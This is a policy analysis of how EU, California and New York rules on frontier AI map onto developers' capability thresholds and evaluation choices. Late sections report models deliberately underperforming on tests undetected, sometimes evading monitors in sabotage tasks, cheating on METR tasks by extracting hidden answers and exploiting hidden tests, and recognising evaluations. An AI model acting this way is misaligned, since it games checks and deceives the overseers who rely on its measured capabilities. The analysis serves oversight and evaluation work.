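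The provider has the burden of proving that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The European Commission expects information about what the model can do or will be able to do, including actual or forecast benchmark results. It also strongly advises providers to include anything else that affects capability, such as the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and methods, the length of text it can handle and the tools it will use. The arguments must "manifestly" call into question the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities, so a few low test scores are unlikely to be enough.

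The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has an easier case than one at 1.1 × 10^26. Its case should also become easier as other developers' models improve, because the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and expects that standard to rise.

Early notification makes the evidence harder to provide, because before training the provider can only forecast the model's scores, perhaps by extrapolating from smaller models. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest comparing the planned model's architecture or functions with those of existing models. The date of comparison can also work against the provider, because the Commission compares the new model with those available when the provider notified. If training takes six months, the leading models may have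 improved considerably by the time the new one is ready.

Existing or planned safeguards do not help a provider contest the classification. In the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. Even if the public only ever encounters the protected model, safeguards can fail, and an exemption would remove the duties that require the provider to keep testing them. The provider can still count its safeguards toward meeting those duties.

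How to treat data filtering is less clear. A provider may remove virology papers from its training data as a safeguard, but the filtering also changes what the model learns, and the Commission lists data curation among the facts relevant to capability. The provider could reasonably include the filtering as evidence of what the model cannot do. This would probably not be enough if the model still matched the leading models in programming, mathematics and other sciences.

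### While the Commission decides, and afterward

Contesting the classification does not suspend the provider's systemic-risk duties, so the provider must assess and mitigate the model's risks while the Commission decides. The guidelines set no deadline for the decision. The duties end when the Commission informs the provider that it has accepted the arguments. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for classification.

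Before the Commission rejects a provider's arguments, the provider has the right to see a draft decision, respond to it and access its file. The Commission must give reasons whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. These safeguards come from the guidelines and general EU law. A separate Commission procedural regulation covers model evaluations and proceedings for fines, but its stated scope does not include contests under Article 52.

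An accepted exemption depends on the facts that the provider presented. The provider must notify the Commission again if any of those facts changes substantially, if it learns that one will, or if the information turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission may then reverse its decision.

For example, suppose the Commission exempts a model partly because it scores poorly on reasoning tests and cannot use tools. If the provider then plans reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning and teach it to use a web browser, it should notify the Commission before that training ends. The added compute might be only 2 percent of the total, so a compute log would not show the change in capabilities. The provider needs to keep a list of the facts behind the exemption and share it with its product teams.

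### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model as systemic-risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the panel had recently held its first meeting. The Commission must base a designation on criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include more than compute. It says in an FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The Commission could therefore designate a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP because it works well as an agent, carrying out actions as well as answering questions.

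The systemic-risk duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of such a designation. If the Commission instead designates a model because the provider failed to notify it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine the provider for that failure.

A provider whose model the Commission designated under the Annex XIII criteria can request a reassessment once six months have passed since the decision, if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 offers no similar procedure to a provider that notified, contested the classification and lost. This matters most to a provider that had only forecasts when it contested the classification and later found that its model performed worse than expected.

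The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. Searches of official pages up to December 2026 found no list and no published notification, exemption or designation. Unpublished ones may exist, since the Commission does not always name the companies it deals with. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission did not identify the developers that received its first formal questions about safety in August 2026. Providers therefore have no public example of a successful challenge to follow.

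### The state filings

California's duties can begin as early as the EU's, because SB 53 covers a company that has "initiated the training" of a frontier model. But the company does not have to tell the state that training has started, and it does not have to publish its first routine document, a transparency report, until it deploys the model. If the company stops training at 6 × 10^25 operations, it may no longer be a frontier developer, but it has no filing in which to explain what happened.

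New York's disclosure statement, required from 1 January 2027, is closer to a company registration. A large frontier developer needs one even to develop a frontier model in the state, so a company that already meets the revenue threshold should file before training begins.

| Filing | When it is due | What it asks for | Room to explain a poor fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | Within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of the provider knowing that it will | The compute estimate and the method | The description of the method, plus arguments against the classification |
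| California transparency report | When the developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model | Information about the model, with no compute figure | No set place, though the developer could add a note |
| New York disclosure statement | Before a large frontier developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state | Names, addresses, principal owners and contacts, plus anything else the office requires | None in the listed contents |

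The missing explanation matters most to a large company that has fine-tuned someone else's model and is unsure whether the original training counts toward its own total. If it files in New York as a precaution, the state will add it to a public list of large frontier developers, and the statement has no designated place where the company can note that its status is in doubt. Before filing, such a company should ask the office how to treat its case. It should also keep a written record of how it interpreted the definition.

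## Matching a developer's capability levels to legal categories

No law maps a developer's own levels, such as High or CB-1, to "systemic risk" in the EU or "catastrophic risk" in the American states, so the developer has to compare the definitions itself.

On the EU side, the main list of risks is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can sign to show how they meet the AI Act's duties. The Code names four systemic risks:

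- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation.

California's SB 53 is narrower. It covers incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

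### What the frameworks cover

OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy and defines the levels High and Critical. The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU Code. In its announcement of 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and said the newer one applies relevant parts of it to legal requirements.

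Anthropic's main framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, is voluntary. In version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company says it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. The policy still matters for reporting because it contains the thresholds behind Anthropic's best-known findings, including CB-1 (help with known types of chemical or biological weapon) and CB-2 (help with novel ones).

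| Risk in the EU Code | SB 53 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Covered | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3 | Two thresholds, for non-novel and novel weapons |
| Radiological and nuclear | Covered | Under research, no level | In scope, but Tier 2 describes only chemical and biological threats | No counterpart |
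| Cyber offence | Covered if the model attacks without meaningful human oversight | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3 | No counterpart |
| Loss of control | Covered | Partial: levels for AI self-improvement only | Tiers 1 to 3, mostly exploratory | Partial: thresholds for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research |
| Harmful manipulation | No counterpart | No counterpart | In scope, but no tiers | No counterpart |

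"No counterpart" means the document sets no level for the risk, though the company may still address it elsewhere. Anthropic, for instance, says it covers other harms through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. But anyone who compares only these frameworks will find a cyber level for OpenAI's models and none for Anthropic's.

Even where a framework covers a risk, it may do so unevenly. OpenAI's governance framework covers all CBRN weapons, but the company explains that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats, and it prioritizes biological tests. A report that gives one tier for "CBRN" could therefore suggest that the company had tested all four kinds of weapon equally. The developer can avoid this by reporting nuclear and radiological risk on a separate line.

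The law can require a company to address a risk that its own framework has dropped, as with harmful manipulation. In April 2025, OpenAI said that it would stop assessing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's explanation that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria for severe harm. Thezvi found this unconvincing, and reports a recommendation generated by o3, an OpenAI model, to restore persuasion as at least a research category.

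OpenAI's criteria help explain the decision. The company fully tracks a capability only if it can measure the capability and the capability could plausibly lead to severe harm. That harm must be impossible to achieve with older tools, and either immediate or irreversible. A propaganda campaign that changes opinions over several years would probably not meet the last condition, even if it had a large effect.

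OpenAI had to address the subject again in its governance framework because the EU Code names it. The company describes its approach as exploratory and says monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. This view is defensible because the effect of a campaign depends heavily on who runs it and how it spreads. But the approach leaves OpenAI with no tier to report before release.

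Loss of control is also difficult to match because the companies divide it up differently. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has levels for AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research, but treats autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards as subjects for research. OpenAI's governance framework combines autonomy and deception in one scale. On that scale, a Tier 2 model does work broadly equivalent to a human expert's on complex, sustained tasks and can "reliably evade detection" by several methods.

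A model could meet only half of that description. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, reports that when researchers pushed it to, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and could sometimes evade monitors during sabotage tasks. Evading monitors sometimes may not count as doing so "reliably", and the overview does not give Astra a loss-of-control tier. Astra's Critical rating covers only cybersecurity, so an official who saw only that rating would not learn about the evasion results.

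### How much harm each text requires

The texts also differ on how much harm makes a risk severe or catastrophic:

| Text | Size of harm |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from one incident |
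| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Generally existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems" |
| EU AI Act | No number of deaths or amount of damage |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people, OpenAI's standard for severe harm is about 40 times SB 53's. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, its financial standard is about 200 times SB 53's. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get enough attention, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms.

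The higher standard still appears to apply in December 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but it classified Astra in September using the cyber test from the 2025 version. The governance framework does not replace that standard. OpenAI says in it that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

Anthropic's standard is higher still. For its own policy, Anthropic rejects SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" and uses the term in what it calls the plain meaning of the words. For novel chemical and biological weapons, it has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions of people. A sentence such as "we found no catastrophic risk" could therefore be true under Anthropic's policy and false under SB 53. A developer should check the definition before copying such a sentence from its own framework into a state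 filing.

OpenAI's governance framework closely follows SB 53, but its figure of 50 counts only deaths, while the law's also counts serious injuries. An incident that killed 10 people and seriously injured 60 would exceed the law's figure but not OpenAI's. OpenAI introduces its figures with "including", so it can still treat such an incident as severe, and SB 53 would require it to.

The kind of financial loss also varies. If a cyberattack stopped a payment network for a week, businesses might lose $5 billion in sales without losing any equipment or money they already had. The lost sales are economic damage, though far below the amount in the Preparedness Framework. It is debatable whether they are also "damage to, or loss of, property" under SB 53, and the developer would need legal advice before leaving them out.

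### A capability that could contribute to 200 deaths

Suppose a developer concludes that its model could contribute to an incident that kills 200 people. This is four times SB 53's figure and well below OpenAI's "thousands", but the number alone does not determine what the developer has to report. The type of incident matters as well:

| Text | The model helps a novice make a known chemical weapon | A criminal directs the model in a cyberattack on hospitals | A group uses the model to spread false stories that start a riot |
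|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | CBRN risk | Cyber offence | Harmful manipulation |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, if the help is expert-level | Probably not, because a person directs the attack | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Tier 2 | Tier 2, if the model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | In scope, but no tier |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High, on the wording of the level | High, on the same condition | No level |
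| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Probably below the threshold | No level | No level |

The chemical case gives different answers because the companies account for severity at different points. OpenAI uses its standard of thousands of deaths when it chooses which risks to track, but its High level has no casualty figure. A model reaches High if its meaningful help enables people with basic technical training to create "known biological or chemical threats". On that wording, the model in this example is High even though 200 deaths would not be severe harm by OpenAI's standard.

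Anthropic includes severity in the threshold. Its non-novel category covers weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and 200 deaths would be hard to describe as catastrophic in the policy's sense. Anthropic could therefore report that the same model had not reached CB-1. Both findings would be true, but both companies would still have to consider the model a potential catastrophic risk under California law.

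If the model helped only experts, even OpenAI's two frameworks could mislead a reader. Tier 1, the lowest tier, includes models that give experts minor help or lower the barriers they face. But a chemist with that help could still kill 200 people. SB 53 could therefore apply to a Tier 1 model if its help was expert-level and made a material contribution.

This gap probably exists because OpenAI adopted SB 53's harm figures but took most of the wording of its CBRN tiers from the Preparedness Framework, where the standard was much higher. Tier 2 for CBRN repeats the framework's test for High, and Tier 3 repeats its test for Critical. OpenAI also makes an overall judgement about risk instead of relying on tiers alone, but a regulator should not read "Tier 1" as "no catastrophic risk".

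In the hospital case, the classification under SB 53 depends largely on how closely the criminal supervises the model. The law's wording about a lack of meaningful human oversight does not fit if he approves every step, but it may fit if he gives the model a goal and returns two days later. OpenAI's level would be the same in both situations because it measures what the model can do. A developer therefore cannot tell from the level alone whether California's wording fits, and would also need a description of the likely attack.

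### Levels that developers set for themselves

Under both the EU Code and SB 53, each developer defines its own capability levels and explains how it uses them. Developers can therefore improve their methods as the science changes, more easily than legislators could amend a statute. However, two reports may not be comparable even if both are truthful.

Suppose a model can help an expert design a dangerous new virus, but the expert's team would still need a world-leading specialist to produce and spread it. The model arguably meets OpenAI's Critical level, which applies if a model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat comparable to the most serious class of biological agents. It does not meet Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, which applies only if the model could replace such a specialist, so that a well-funded team could complete the whole process from design to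 deployment.

Anthropic describes the specialists as a small group, perhaps hundreds of people worldwide, and the team as having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs. OpenAI's test doesn't include similar details. Two companies with identical results could disagree simply because one threshold covers the design of a weapon and the other covers the whole project.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research may be easier to reach than OpenAI's. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires either a superhuman research agent or a full generation of model improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, at a pace the company can sustain for several months. Anthropic's threshold requires either AI progress at double its earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase, or models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and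 engineers at a competitive cost.

If automation tripled the rate of progress at both companies, Anthropic's threshold would probably be met, but OpenAI's speed test would not. OpenAI's model could still qualify under OpenAI's other test. So a regulator cannot correct for the differences by assuming one company is always stricter.

A regulator could learn more by asking developers to describe a model's capability in words as well as report its level. "Helps a novice make known chemical weapons" is easier to compare across companies than "High" or "CB-1". The comparison would still be rough, because companies use different tests to decide when a model has that capability.

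### High-impact capabilities

Unlike these levels, the EU's systemic-risk class has a standard that rises whenever the most advanced models improve. A model belongs in the class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

For example, suppose the leading models score 60 on a broad set of tests in January and 80 in December. A model released in January with a score of 62 has high-impact capabilities, but an equally capable model that another developer releases in December probably does not. If the law used a fixed capability level instead, both models would fall in the same category.

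Developers keep their capability levels fixed partly by comparing new models with what was available in a particular year. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological and chemical weapons to the tools available in 2021, and defines its High level for self-improvement relative to its researchers' work in 2024. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold is based on what a team would need if the best AI models were still those of 2023. Without such dates, a new model might appear to add little danger just because earlier models already offered similar help.

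A model can therefore be in the EU class without reaching any company level. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Those models were among the most advanced available, so they could still have had high-impact capabilities.

A model might also reach High for cybersecurity without matching the leading models in general, if it is excellent at finding software flaws but scores poorly on most tests. The European Commission could still place such a model in the systemic-risk class under its wider criteria. But a High rating alone is not evidence that a model has high-impact capabilities, and a low internal level is not strong evidence that it lacks them.

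A relative class identifies the models most likely to create new and poorly understood risks, while a fixed level shows whether a known danger is present. The relative class has a serious weakness for reporting because a developer cannot apply it without information about other companies' models, including some it cannot test. The fixed level may miss a danger for which nobody has written a level.

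### Reached, treated as reached, or not ruled out

A form may require a developer to answer only "yes" or "no" on whether a model has reached a particular capability level, but developers' findings are often less definite. In 2026, OpenAI used at least three kinds of finding for its models' cybersecurity capabilities.

The first change came with a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* found that the model's predecessor was very capable in cybersecurity but did not reach High. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High. Because it could not rule this out, it treated the model as High and applied the safeguards for that level.

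The qualification soon disappeared from public statements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the model as "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). This suggests that OpenAI had established that the model reached the High level, when it had only declined to rule that out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) was more careful, referring to the first model that the company had "treated as High".

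On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, it said that Astra met the threshold. By then, experts had watched the model find previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks.

A single yes-or-no answer would hide these differences:

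| Model and date | OpenAI's finding | Has the model reached the level? | Did OpenAI apply safeguards because of the finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Does not reach High | No | The finding did not require High safeguards |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February | Treated as High | Not established | Yes |
| Astra, 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Not established | Yes, while it continued testing |
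| Astra, 1 September | Meets Critical | Yes | Yes |

"Cannot rule out" describes the evidence about a model's capability, and "treated as High" describes the company's decision in response. Both descriptions applied to GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI explains in its governance framework that it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A reporting form therefore needs separate fields for the evidence and the decision.

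A "yes" for GPT-5.3-Codex would be cautious, but it would overstate what OpenAI knew. Someone using the answers to track progress might conclude that the company had demonstrated High capability in February. A "no" would be worse for safety, because it would group the model with models clearly below the level, and an official might see no reason to ask further questions.

For Astra, the choice would change the reported date of the first Critical model by 25 days. It could also mislead an official about how much work had stopped. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that some training and evaluations that met the new security requirements continued while others remained paused. An official who received a "yes" on 7 August might have expected all work on Astra to stop, because the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further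 development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, the company's threshold at the time for automating entry-level AI research. But it added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, although its policy required one only if the model had crossed the threshold.

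A form would record "no" for both Opus 4.6 and a much weaker model, although the extra report shows that Anthropic did not consider them equivalent. OpenAI might have described similar evidence as "cannot rule out" and answered "yes". The companies' answers would then differ because of their policies on doubtful cases, even if the models had the same capabilities.

A precautionary "yes" should not count against a developer, because treating every "yes" as proof of danger would give companies a reason to answer "no" when in doubt. A developer with only a yes-or-no field should answer the exact question on the form and attach the original finding. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the answer is "yes" if the question is whether the developer applies the safeguards for High, but neither "yes" nor "no" is accurate without a note if the question is whether the model has reached High.

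Safeguard labels can be mistaken for capability levels. Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) once described both models and protections, but since October 2024 it has referred only to safeguards. A company that writes "ASL-3" in a capability field has described how it protects the model instead of what the model can do. The company may have adopted those safeguards because the model crossed a capability threshold, or because it could not rule that out.

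### When a developer changes its levels

Capability levels can be compared over time only if they keep the same meaning, which a policy rewrite can easily change. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy behind that finding with version 3.0.

The old AI R&D-4 threshold applied to a model that could fully automate entry-level research work. The current policy has no such level. Its automated research threshold is much higher, requiring either a model that could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff or a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

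Suppose a model could do all the work of a junior researcher but none of the work of a senior one. It would have crossed AI R&D-4 if released in January, but an identical model released in August would not cross the current threshold. If the two filings recorded only whether each model crossed the "AI research threshold", a regulator might conclude that Anthropic's models had become less capable.

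Crossing a threshold also no longer has the same consequences. Under an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or had the required safeguards. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

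The rewrite was the largest change, but several smaller ones also affect comparisons:

| Version | Date | Change to the levels |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | ASL labels stop referring to models |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | The AI research threshold becomes two levels, and Anthropic adds a CBRN threshold about help to state weapons programs |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites the policy |
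| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic clarifies what it means by doubling the rate of AI progress |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Anthropic revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Anthropic revises the automated research threshold again |

Anthropic's weapons thresholds also narrowed, from CBRN weapons in 2025 to only chemical and biological weapons now. If a filing had a CBRN field in both years, a finding under the current thresholds would cover less of that field than one under the 2025 thresholds.

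Version 3.0 had described AI compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean either that AI progress was twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. In the April revision, Anthropic clarified that it meant the first, and noted that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress, since computing power and other factors can limit it.

In its example, developers normally use three times as much compute each year and also make their training methods three times as efficient, so "effective" compute grows ninefold a year. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of improvement in one, which multiplies effective compute by 9 × 9, or 81. Simply doubling the yearly figure would give 18 and set the threshold much too low.

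In the July revision, Anthropic also decided that a doubling from AI tools does not cross the threshold if it only keeps progress at its previous rate, because the threshold is meant to detect an acceleration that is likely to continue. For example, if progress has long been ninefold a year but would now have slowed to threefold without AI tools, the tools have doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, because 3 × 3 is 9. Overall progress, however, is the same as before. A developer that read the earlier wording differently could have reported "yes" on the same facts.

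Anthropic describes the April changes as mostly clarifications, but acknowledges in its change log that some changes to the research threshold are substantive. Revising a threshold can be sensible if a company finds that the original wording doesn't describe the danger it had in mind. But Anthropic acknowledges that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and each revision makes it harder to compare earlier and later findings.

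A developer can make its findings easier to compare by recording the framework version with each one. When it changes a threshold, it can also reassess its most recent model under the new threshold and report both results, to show how much of any difference in findings comes from the new definition. If reassessment would take too long, the developer can at least keep the test results and the reasons for its original decision so that someone can compare the models later.

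OpenAI may soon face the same issue. In August, it said it needed to go beyond its current Preparedness Framework. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes new requirements, including safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough) and stronger evidence during training that models behave as intended. If OpenAI also changes the definition of Critical, a later model could fall short of the new level and still be more dangerous than Astra, which reached Critical under the 2025 definition.

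## Measuring whether a model has reached a capability level

A developer can only test indirectly whether a model has reached a capability level written in words. The developer has to choose a task that stands in for the danger, decide which version of the model to test and which tools to give it, run the test, score the results, set a cut-off, and judge whether the model has reached the level. Two careful developers can make different choices at any of these steps and report different findings about the same model.

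Take OpenAI's High level for biology, which concerns a model's help to novices:

| Step | One defensible choice | Another | How the answer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy task | Written questions for the model | Novices doing laboratory work with the model's help | A model can know the answers without helping a novice succeed |
| Version and tools | The product as sold | A version without safeguards, with the best available tools | Refusals can hide what the model knows |
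| Run | One attempt per task | Ten attempts | A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65 percent of the time |
| Score | Count cheating as failure | Count it as success | The model gets no credit or full credit for a leaked answer |
| Cut-off | Help that raises success by a fifth | Help that doubles it | A model that raises success by half passes only the lower cut-off |
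| Judgement | Rely on this test alone | Also weigh other tests and the trend among earlier models | A doubtful result may no longer decide the finding |

### Choosing a task that stands in for the danger

Written questions are the cheapest way to estimate a model's capability, and by 2025 leading models were outperforming experts on written tests of laboratory planning, troubleshooting and biological knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory.

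The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

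Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed all three tasks. By this measure, the models did not help. But a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked within the tasks. A developer could therefore report expert-level knowledge from written tests, no effect from completed tasks, or a modest effect from partial progress.

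Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the written test results and the laboratory results. First, experts write the test questions, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. If so, the written tests overstate the danger from novices. Second, the participants may have used the models poorly. In the AI group, 40 percent never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. In that case, the trial understates what a more practiced user could do.

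The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even a high completion rate would not have shown that a novice could carry out a whole project. It was also slow. The last session was in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. A developer that needs a finding before each release will usually have to rely on faster tests and explain how well they predict practical results.

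### Which version to test

Testing an early version gives a developer more time to act on the result, but further training can make that result out of date. For example, a model might solve 30 percent of a set of cybersecurity tasks in May and 55 percent in July, after another round of reinforcement learning. If the cut-off is 50 percent, the May test would place the model below it, even though the version customers receive is above it. The extra training may barely change the compute total, as with OpenAI's o1.

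In the final weeks of the biology trial, the AI group gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so the result is an average over a changing set of models.

The developer must also decide whether to test with safeguards on. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 hazardous questions correctly, and a filter blocks 76 of those answers. The model scores 80 percent without the filter and 4 percent with it. The 4 percent score shows what an ordinary user could get from the product, provided nobody finds a way around the filter. A provider needs the 80 percent score, which measures the model's capability, for the EU classification because the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model.

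Hong and colleagues tested models without their safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received both the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably with fewer restrictions. When a developer provides two versions, each result should be labeled with the version that produced it.

### The software around the model

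A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It determines what input the model receives, what information it can retain and which tools it can use. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports results for one model in two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal.

In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model works through a problem before acting:

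| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The best Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run. OpenAI had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

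The Standard harness gives every company's model the same interface, so Astra's best score there, 62.7 percent, is the better figure for comparing it with its rivals. Its best score of 99.9 percent is more relevant to what someone could do with Astra, because the features that produced it are part of what OpenAI offers. A low score in a basic harness is therefore weak evidence that a model falls short of a dangerous level.

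Scores become misleading when writers compare results from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. Only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Measured the same way, Astra's score was about eight times Sol's instead of nearly thirteen times.

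ARC Prize also tested Astra in an advanced harness that let it write and run code. Astra built its own maze solvers and planning programs, and ARC Prize says these results describe the model and its tools together. Testing the two together is usually right for a cybersecurity level, since an attacker would have such tools too.

### Scoring a model that cheats

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June 2026, it detected more cheating than for any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

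The time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | METR gives none in its summary |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three as intended, cheats on four and fails the other three. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 50 percent if the evaluator excludes those four attempts. Since a time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 50 percent of the time, these tasks could be beyond the model's horizon, within it or exactly at it, depending on how the evaluator scores cheating.

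The effect is larger when a suite has few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval around the 71-hour estimate is so wide.

Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting it as success overstates the model's ability at the intended task, although finding a flaw in the test software is a skill that matters for cybersecurity. Excluding attempts that involved cheating avoids choosing between the two but discards evidence. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how much a model cheats.

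If a framework set a level at 50 hours, Sol would be below it by METR's standard method and above it by the other two. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. A report that gave only "11.3 hours" and "not Critical" would wrongly suggest that the conclusion came from the time horizon.

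### Models that recognize a test

METR also found that Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. A model that recognizes a test of dangerous capabilities could deliberately do badly, as Astra could when OpenAI's researchers pushed it to. Low scores can therefore be misleading, as can high scores that result from cheating.

METR was reassured that Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI detected and shared incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. But METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because a clean result could mean either that a model behaves well or that it has learned to hide its misbehavior.

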